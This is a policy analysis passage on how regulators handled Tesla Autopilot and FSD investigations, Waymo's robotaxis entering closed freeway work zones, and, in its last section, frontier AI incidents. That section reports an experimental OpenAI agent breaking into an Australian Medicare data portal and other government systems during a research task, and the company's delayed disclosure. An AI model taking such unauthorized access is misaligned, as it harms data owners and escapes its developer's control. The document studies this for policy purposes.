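NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on June 29, 2021, about six weeks before it opened the Autopilot case. Under the order, the agency uses its power to demand reports from named companies, which now number 106. A company must report a serious enough crash if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system switches itself off, or the driver takes over, just before the collision.

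Before the order, manufacturers' quarterly reports to NHTSA covered deaths and injuries only where someone had alleged a defect. The reports did not identify cars with driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

The new reports added a lot to the Autopilot investigation. Of the 467 crashes it relied on, 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the press. Drivers' complaints accounted for 12 and the older death and injury reports for 10. Tesla supplied 259, and some crashes came from more than one source. Complaints and the older reports alone would have revealed very little of the pattern. If NHTSA had issued a similar order after Williston, it might have found the pattern years earlier.

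The data also have serious gaps. According to NHTSA, companies have sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the data alone. Investigators have to ask for mileage separately in each case.

#### The 2025 changes

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The latest version took effect on June 16, 2025:

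| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, a hospital trip or an injured pedestrian or cyclist | Within one day, with an update in ten | Within five days |
| Driver assistance crash where the only trigger is a towed vehicle | Report required | No report |
| Minor crashes of automated vehicles | All of them, monthly | Mainly those above $1,000 in damage, or where the automated vehicle hit something |
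| A month with nothing to report | Report required | No report |

Companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations (NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025)). NHTSA estimated that the order's changes would help cut the industry's yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

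NHTSA's main argument for dropping the one-day deadline was that companies needed staff on call at weekends while the agency's own follow-up "often did not occur for several days". It added that most companies called the agency directly after a notable crash anyway. This is reasonable, and five days is still fast compared with an investigation that takes years. But the agency adjusted the deadline to its own slow response, and voluntary calls are a poor substitute for a deadline. When Cruise spoke to NHTSA the day after its San Francisco crash, for example, it did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

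At the start of the Trump administration, some speculated that NHTSA would repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The order survived, and in May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years. It had earlier planned to propose a rule that would make the reporting permanent, according to Mondaq.

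#### What the public cannot see

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for the name or version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still receives all three, so the redactions do not slow its investigations. They mainly prevent outsiders from finding a pattern the agency has missed or judging whether it is acting on what it knows.

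In a June letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted these details (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Consumer Reports also objected to the redactions in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, though it supported extending the order.

The effect is visible in news of recent deaths. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that a Tesla had crossed a highway median in New Jersey and killed a man. Driver assistance was on, and the details were redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three other cases in which driver assistance was on and the details were redacted. Both headlines name two systems because the public record does not settle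 which one was in use. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is Tesla's more capable driver assistance system, which also handles city streets. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must keep watching.

The senators were also concerned about Tesla's claims that FSD was up to ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. It compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. It also counted a crash only if FSD had been on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30. Each choice makes FSD look safer than a like-for-like comparison would. The senators asked NHTSA to add mileage and incidents that do not end in a crash to the order. With the mileage, NHTSA could check such claims itself. The agency has described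 the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies.

### The Tesla files since 2024

Since the recall, NHTSA's attention has moved from Autopilot to FSD and then to Tesla's robotaxis.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 25, 2024 | 2,031,220 | Apparently still open |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 17, 2024 | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | Upgraded March 18, 2026; questions sent July 2, 2026 |
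| FSD breaking traffic law | October 7, 2025 | 2,882,566 | Questions sent December 3, 2025 |
| How Tesla certified the Cybercab | September 3, 2026 | About 1,000 | Opened |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 9, 2026 | About 1,000 | Opened |

In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its system and relying on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA found nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or similar conditions had obscured the cameras' view. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

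The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla did not report it under the order until June 27, 2024. The next day it began work on an update to the software. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It told the agency that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis of whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA then took 106 days to send its first questions. Among other things, it asked for every internal message about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to what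 Tesla understood about the limits of cameras (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

The other FSD case, on traffic violations, began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the most common complaints are of cars entering an intersection on a red light and moving into lanes of oncoming traffic. Several cars failed at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since addressed the problem there. Drivers' complaints accounted for 44 of the 58 incidents, because the Standing General Order covers only crashes.

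NHTSA argued that drivers using Autopilot had time to react but were not paying attention. In this case, it is asking whether FSD can act so suddenly that even an attentive driver cannot stop it. If so, Tesla could not answer that the driver was responsible for supervising, and better attention checks would not be an adequate fix. NHTSA sent its first questions 57 days after opening the case (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025)).

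Railroad crossings are also part of that case. In a separate letter, published by Senator Markey's office, senators complained that NHTSA had done no more than acknowledge reports of FSD failing at crossings and say it was in contact with Tesla. They wanted a formal investigation.

Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla certified that it met every federal safety standard that applied. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Zoox had instead obtained an exemption for its unconventional robotaxi. An exemption limits the number of vehicles and brings closer oversight. If Tesla's reading of the standards holds, a company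 could avoid those conditions by certifying its own car.

Members of the public can also petition NHTSA to investigate a defect. On September 23, a petitioner submitted three video links as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis, both Cybercabs and Model Ys, were speeding in active school zones. The agency opened a file 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition. The file lists no crashes (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

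Some investigations end without action. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency opened the case in 2022, when its target for this stage was 120 days. If the hazard was low, the delay did little harm to drivers, but Tesla spent about four years under investigation over a problem that did not justify a recall.

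### California and the names

In 2017 NHTSA treated the name "Autopilot" as outside its investigation. But in July 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The DMV could do this because it licenses car manufacturers and dealers. It also issues permits for automated vehicles, but a Level 2 system like Tesla's does not need one.

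An administrative law judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive, and recommended suspending its licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The state's DMV held back the penalty to give Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, so the suspension did not take effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of Full Self-Driving.

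The California DMV's case against Tesla took about 41 months from accusation to ruling, longer than the 28 months NHTSA needed to get from opening its main investigation to a recall. The DMV had suspended Cruise only 22 days after a crash, under a rule that allows it to suspend a driverless permit immediately for safety, but it had to prove deception at a hearing before it could act against Tesla's licenses. The DMV's attitude toward industry can hardly explain such a large gap, since it suspended Cruise during the Tesla case.

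Neither NHTSA's recall nor California's ruling dealt with the whole problem. The recall changed the warnings but not the Autopilot name, which may have encouraged drivers to ignore them. The ruling changed how Tesla marketed the software without requiring changes to the software itself.

### Legal design, staff or favor

Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla needed no federal approval to release Autopilot in October 2015, and NHTSA had no permit to suspend while it investigated. A permit that NHTSA could suspend would have given Tesla a reason to help finish the investigation quickly, though it would not have guaranteed a better decision.

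Meeting the burden of proof also took time. If Tesla had refused a recall, the government might have had to persuade a court that a system was defective even though it worked as designed and the drivers had ignored the instructions. More than half of the 956 crashes could not be used as evidence for this, so the agency had to collect many cases to find a pattern it could defend in court.

It is less clear how much evidence NHTSA needed. Its strongest finding, that Autopilot's weak checks on driver attention did not match the system's capabilities, came partly from comparing Autopilot with other companies' systems. NHTSA could have made that comparison without waiting for hundreds of crashes. By June 2022 it was confident enough to upgrade the case, but the talks with Tesla did not begin until 16 months later.

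NHTSA also limited itself in some ways, as when it turned down the NTSB's requests after the Williston and Tempe crashes. With a federal standard for monitoring drivers, NHTSA would only have needed to show that Tesla failed to meet it, which is much simpler than proving a defect from crash patterns.

If NHTSA had gone easy on Tesla, its Tesla cases should have moved more slowly than others. Comparing them with the inspector general's sample of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 suggests that most did not:

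| Tesla case | Stage | Days open | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016–2017 | Preliminary evaluation | 205 | 617 |
| Autopilot, 2021–2022 | Preliminary evaluation | 299 | 617 |
| Autopilot, 2022–2024 | Engineering analysis | 687 | 1,001 |
| FSD in poor visibility, 2024–2026 | Preliminary evaluation | 517 | 617 |
| Autopilot recall query, from 2024 | Recall query | About 950, if still open | 488 |

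The sample is small, and unfinished cases pull its averages down, which makes Tesla's figures look even better by comparison, except for the recall query and the four-year braking case. Every stage in the table still overran the target that applied when the sample was audited, so NHTSA was slow with other manufacturers as well as Tesla.

Staffing explains less of the delay than one might expect, since NHTSA's defect divisions had grown by more than half between the Williston crash and the start of the main Autopilot case. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 30 of the agency's roughly 800 employees, including several specialists in vehicle automation. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was then leading the administration's cost-cutting effort, an obvious conflict of interest.

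The staff cuts came after the 2023 recall, so they cannot explain the wait for it, though they may have slowed the later cases. The poor-visibility evaluation took 517 days, compared with 299 for Autopilot, and a staff shortage could also explain the long gap before the agency's first questions in 2026. But the evaluation began four months before the dismissals and raised new technical questions about cameras and software. The inspector general had also found slow correspondence years before the cuts.

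The government's wish to promote the industry shows more clearly in its policy than in the pace of its investigations. In April 2025 the Transportation Department announced a framework for automated vehicles whose first two actions were to ease crash reporting and widen exemptions from safety standards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, called the changes first steps toward making America "a more welcoming environment" for new automotive technology, quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The agency still went on to open the traffic-law case, upgrade the visibility case and begin its Cybercab audit on the first day of service. A government set on protecting Tesla would probably not have done all this, though opening a case costs a company much less than a recall.

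The redactions are the hardest part to explain by the law's design, because NHTSA can reject an unjustified claim of confidentiality without studying a crash or proving a defect. Under the order, companies can request confidentiality but are not guaranteed it, and NHTSA's chief counsel decides. The two senators asked the agency to explain in writing, by July 6, 2026, why it allowed Tesla to withhold the details. In Tesla's reports of the deaths that became public that autumn, the accounts of what happened were still confidential.

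## Waymo in 2026: the same fault in several states

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed freeway work zones 13 times, first in Phoenix and then in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company stopped its freeway rides, recalled the software and resumed the rides, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and no other state is known to have done the same. But Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every state both times, which left officials elsewhere with little to decide and makes the states' responses harder to compare.

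### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. The next day the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events. It restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how Waymo tracked and responded to closures. Waymo gave this account in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

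On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. According to the filing, the software failed to recognize the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. For example, a car focused on avoiding a slowing truck may steer into the empty lane behind the cones. The April measures dealt mostly with planned closures, so they were unlikely to prevent this.

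Elliot Slade, a Bay Area passenger, posted a video and wrote that the car "blasted through cones" and sped past construction trucks with police behind it. SFist (2026) reported that a second video from Slade showed a remote Waymo operator taking over before the incident began.

Waymo replied that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Over the 38 days from the first Phoenix event to the Bay Area cluster, that is about 380,000 passages, or one failure in every 29,000. The failure rate on freeways must have been higher, because the 10,000 presumably includes city streets. The failures also came in clusters, because all the cars run the same software and can repeat the same mistake until somebody stops them.

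### The company's pause and its repair

Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19, the day after the Bay Area events, and suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It had just halted all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into floodwater.

Waymo did not mention any specific incident when it announced the freeway pause. The public learned about the 13 events a month later, from the recall filing. Regulators seem to have known sooner, since EVMagz quoted Waymo as saying it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators". That is much better than Cruise's conduct in 2023, although Waymo did not say when it told Arizona about the first Phoenix events.

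The company's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall a week later. The June 17 filing covered all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. It was the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet, according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Earlier recalls dealt with flooded roads, stopped school buses, and collisions with gates and utility poles.

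The new software made the cars better at recognizing freeway work zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards, and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a zone. In the amended filing of July 2, published by NHTSA, the company said it had begun to resume freeway driving on June 25 and that every affected car had the software by June 29. Public freeway rides began returning on July 29, starting in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

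Waymo decided for itself what the repair had to achieve and when it was good enough, as the recall system allows. California may have looked at the fix privately, but no state is known to have set conditions for Waymo's return.

On August 14, 16 days after the rides began returning, CPUC staff approved a request from Waymo (CPUC (2026)), allowing it to expand its service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The CPUC still leaves driving safety to the DMV, as it did when it approved Cruise's expansion in 2023.

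### November

The repair did not fix the problem. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company said none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury.

The DMV cited two events. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It briefly used the shoulder before an officer swerved in front of it. Video of the second event spread widely.

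On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways without a human driver. The order restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working.

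The DMV did not publicize the order. It became public on November 17, when the *San Francisco Business Times* reported it (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). For six days, passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin had no way of knowing that California considered the same cars dangerous on freeways. A government trying to protect public trust would be expected to announce such an order at once.

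By November 17 Waymo had also paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered these rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Austin had not been on the May list, so Waymo had apparently added it after the recall. The company continued to test on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

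On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final repair and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The other was for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In one case a car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

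The two halts differed mainly in who acted first and who controls the return:

| | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Seven cars in Bay Area work zones | Three cars in a Route 101 closure and one at a traffic break |
| First to stop the cars | Waymo, one day later | California DMV, six days after the Route 101 closure |
| Who decides on the return | Waymo | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere |
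| Time off the freeways | 37 days for any driverless driving, 71 for public rides | Still off in early December |

It is unclear why Waymo did not stop first in November, as it had in May. Seven cars failing in one day was a more obvious emergency than eight incidents over five weeks. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But by then Waymo had already tried once to fix the problem, so each new incident was a sign that the fix had failed.

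The DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the incursions had continued despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported. The phrase probably refers to Waymo's own pause rather than to state restrictions in the spring. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations", and the California Assembly's count in June listed DMV action against only Pony.ai and Cruise.

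If so, the DMV relied on a company pause in May, which was reasonable while the cars were off the freeways. But without an order of its own, the department had no formal say in when they returned. Arizona's governor gained that say in 2018 by suspending Uber after the company had already parked its cars, and the DMV gained it in November by banning Waymo from California's freeways. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable, and by early December it had not announced that it was lifting the ban.

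### What California's 2026 rules changed

The freeway order was a targeted restriction, which the DMV could not impose until California adopted its new rules on April 28, 2026. Besides a fleet's size and location, officials can now limit its speed or the weather in which it operates. It took them 32 months to get this power after they negotiated a fleet cut with Cruise in August 2023. They published a draft of the rules in April 2025, and a further comment period on revisions ended that December, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*.

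The Waymo order shows why the new power was useful. Under the old rules, officials who wanted a binding order would have had to stop Waymo's whole driverless service in California, though most of its trips did not involve freeway construction. A sanction that large is hard to defend when nobody has been hurt, so officials might have waited for more evidence or for an injury. The new power let them stop only the freeway driving, and Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets.

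The DMV took six days to act against Waymo and 22 to act against Cruise. The new power probably helped, but the Waymo case was also simpler. The DMV did not have to work out what a company had concealed, and Highway Patrol officers had seen one of the incidents. Waymo also had a record of the same failure from the spring.

Restricting where cars can drive works only for faults confined to those places, and the freeway ban does not cover Waymo's trouble with school buses or with officers directing traffic at intersections. In mid-November NHTSA opened a recall query into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported violations involving stopped school buses had happened after the company said it had fixed the software. The DMV could impose other limits, such as keeping cars away from schools at certain hours, but it would need to understand each fault well enough to choose the right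 limit.

The rules also changed what the state can find out and how quickly emergency crews can clear an area. According to the California DMV, companies must:

- answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds
- tell their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an electronic order from local emergency officials
- report system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck, and miles driven
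- meet training and licensing standards for the staff who assist or drive the cars remotely

San Francisco's fire department lacked these tools when driverless cars blocked its crews in 2023. The mileage reports will also let the DMV calculate incident rates, which NHTSA still cannot do from its own crash reports.

The DMV may still not hear about a car that enters a closed lane. Its summary of the new data does not mention such events, and a car that drives past the cones without hitting anything has neither crashed nor become stuck. Police notices for traffic violations began on July 1, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. They could alert the department to incursions, but only when an officer sees them. The DMV named only the November 5 and 6 events in its public statements, so it may not have known about each of the October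 ones as they happened.

### Arizona, Texas and Florida

Arizona had a reason to act before California did. All six April events happened in Phoenix, and the state can suspend or revoke a company's permission for breaking the law. No suspension or revocation is known, but the case for either was modest. Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day of the second cluster, nobody had been hurt, and officials may have talked to the company privately. Arizona's usual preference for light rules would also have led to no order, so it is hard to tell from the spring events which reason mattered.

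Waymo's return to the freeways in July is a better test of Arizona's response. It began in Phoenix, where the company's cars had first failed. Arizona could have asked for proof that the repair worked before Waymo carried passengers on the freeways again. If it did, neither the state nor the company is known to have said so.

Texas has more power over self-driving companies than it did when Cruise's cars were running there in 2023. Under Senate Bill 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025, a company needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or freight commercially with nobody at the wheel. The company must state that its cars can obey traffic law and bring themselves to a safe stop if the system fails, and must give emergency services a plan for dealing with them. The department does not test how well the cars drive, but it can suspend, revoke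 or restrict the authorization if it finds that they endanger the public. By November, Texas therefore had powers much like California's.

There is no public record of Texas using it over freeways. None of the work-zone incidents whose locations are public happened there, so Texas had less cause than Arizona. An earlier problem in Austin shows how little local bodies in Texas could do. By November 2025 the city's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and it asked the company to stop driving when students were traveling to and from school. The district could only ask, so an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to find out whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo recalled the software in December, and NHTSA is now examining that repair.

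Florida had the weakest powers of the three. Since 2019 its law has allowed automated vehicles to drive with nobody aboard. It requires no safety permit that officials could suspend, and it prevents cities from adding their own rules. Police can enforce traffic law, but a binding limit on where Waymo drives in Miami would probably have to come from a new law, a court or the federal government.

So no state is known to have stopped the cars before the company did in April or May. In November California ordered them to stop, and Waymo then stopped in the other states too, so those markets benefited from an order their own governments had not made. California has more staff, more data and a stricter permit than the other states, and Waymo has good reason to avoid explaining why cars that are too dangerous for Los Angeles are safe in Phoenix.

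But California's order applies only in California, so Waymo can put passengers back on freeways in Phoenix, Miami or Austin without satisfying the DMV, unless officials there object. Waymo started with Phoenix in July, as Cruise did when it returned to public roads in 2024. If Waymo again resumes outside California first, Arizona, Florida and Texas will have to decide whether to rely on the company's judgment of its own repair. Their decisions would allow a much clearer comparison of their attitudes than anything that happened in 2026.

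California's courtship of Waymo does not seem to have slowed the DMV. In November 2025 the department had greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could drive (CBS News), and the company had become by far the most visible success of the state's permit system. The DMV still imposed its restriction within a week. The CPUC let Waymo expand two weeks after its freeway rides began returning. As with Cruise in 2023, the DMV, which is responsible for judging the driving, was the stricter agency.

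### The case against the ban

Waymo's best argument is its safety record. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

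Waymo's mileage is large enough to take the injury figures seriously but too small for a precise comparison of deaths, because human drivers at the national average would have had only about three fatalities over that distance. Outsiders can check parts of the comparison because Waymo publishes its mileage and must report its crashes to NHTSA, which makes its safety claim much stronger than Tesla's claims about FSD.

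Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier. Some of the 270 million miles came from cars running software that Waymo replaced in the June recall. Reimer also thinks that for the service to grow, the cars must be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers, not just somewhat safer.

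Using the record to argue against the freeway ban has a more specific problem. Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about six months before the May pause, so most of its miles probably came from city streets. A car that drives past cones at highway speed without hitting anyone also does not count as an injury crash, so the fleet's average can be excellent even if one unusual situation remains very dangerous to road crews.

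The ban could still reduce safety overall if passengers switch to human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have ten injury crashes on the trips that Waymo's cars would otherwise have made on freeways. If the 82 percent figure held on freeways, Waymo would have had about two, so moving all of those trips to human drivers would add about eight. The increase would be smaller if some passengers took a train or stayed in a Waymo that used city streets, though trips on city streets have their own risk because they take longer and pass more intersections and pedestrians.

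Estimating the real effect would require trip records showing how many former freeway passengers still ride with Waymo, a survey of what the rest do instead, a freeway crash rate for Waymo's cars, and an estimate of the danger to construction workers. That danger is hard to measure because none of the cars has hit a worker yet.

People who worry about the burden of restrictions should still find this one easier to accept than a full suspension, because it leaves most of the service running and ends when Waymo can show that the fault is fixed. Their objection would be stronger if Waymo produced that evidence and the DMV took months to review it.

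## Frontier AI incidents so far and the rules that apply

California could bar Waymo from its freeways because the company needed the state's permission to drive there with nobody at the wheel. Governments have much less control over the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health data site. Australia learned of the breach from an OpenAI email in September. Australia had no permit to suspend and no law requiring AI companies to report such a breach. California and the European Union have reporting rules for frontier AI, and New York and Illinois will have them in 2027. Most of these rules probably would not have covered the breach, and only the EU's allow officials to take a model off the market.

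### The Medicare breach

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching websites and running code. OpenAI trains and tests its models partly by having them answer research questions from published information. In this case, the question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The experimental model ran without all the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account.

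The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, it turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance program. It ran commands on the portal's server without a password, copied internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read anyone's medical records. The timing comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

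OpenAI also reported activity on three other government sites, and not all of it was clearly a breach. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. In New South Wales, an agent requested and received job logs and configuration data from a public crime-mapping tool. Agents downloaded material from the Institute of Health and Welfare that appears to have been public already. Any reporting law has to define which of these cases count as incidents.

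### Ninety-two days

Senior officials in Canberra found out 92 days after the breach:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI |
| September 10 to September 19 | 9 | OpenAI and Services Australia, but not the prime minister's office or the national cyber security coordinator |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another breach led it to search its records of earlier training and testing. It began the search after disclosing in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by August 12. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". He conceded that giving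 partial information early would have been better, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

It is fair to wait a few days to get the facts, but the security hole in the government's server was still open, and Services Australia could not close it without knowing about it. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not written.

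The email went to an inbox, checked once a day, where the public reports security flaws. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's public statement 18 days later, on September 28, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Even so, the email gave Services Australia less reason to hurry, much as Cruise's first written report gave NHTSA less reason by leaving out the dragging.

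The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Cybersecurity staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until September 19. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that incident procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a case like this. The agency had a process for patching the software flaw, but nothing in that process prompted staff to ask what it meant that an AI company's model had found and used the flaw without being told to.

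### What Australia did about it

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, called it unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and promised to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. It also tightened network restrictions and monitoring in its research. OpenAI chose these changes itself, as Waymo chose its own fix in the spring, and no Australian authority is known to have ordered or checked them.

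The government set out its plans on November 10, 52 days after the news reached Albanese's office. A new regulator would be able to fine companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Its AI laws are not due to begin until 2027. The announcement described penalties but no power to stop a company from running a model.

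It is unsettled whether OpenAI broke existing law. Albanese did not answer directly when asked if the company had avoided charges because it had not technically committed a crime. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, said that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". The law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australian criminal and privacy law might apply when an AI system accesses data without permission. One difficulty is that hacking offenses generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says it did not intend any of this.

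The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offense to get around that problem. A company would be guilty if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would argue about the company's precautions, which leave records, and would not need to prove that anyone had wanted the break-in.

### Was Australia courting the industry?

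In December 2025, OpenAI launched a national program in Australia with local partners that included building AI infrastructure, and it partnered with the Australian company NextDC on a large data center in Sydney (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic had a local partner for an even larger one in Queensland. Economists expect the country's data center construction to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). In July 2026, before Australia knew of the breach, Albanese argued that national AI standards would "enhance our appeal to international investors", as quoted in The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*.

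The government had also kept its rules light. Three months before the breach, *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) pointed out that the government had dropped a plan for an advisory body of AI experts and offered a National AI Plan that stressed investment in data centers, telecommunications and training. The National AI Plan left AI risks to existing laws and regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Arizona was in a fairly similar position in 2018, when its government had chosen to have few rules and found after an incident that it had little to enforce.

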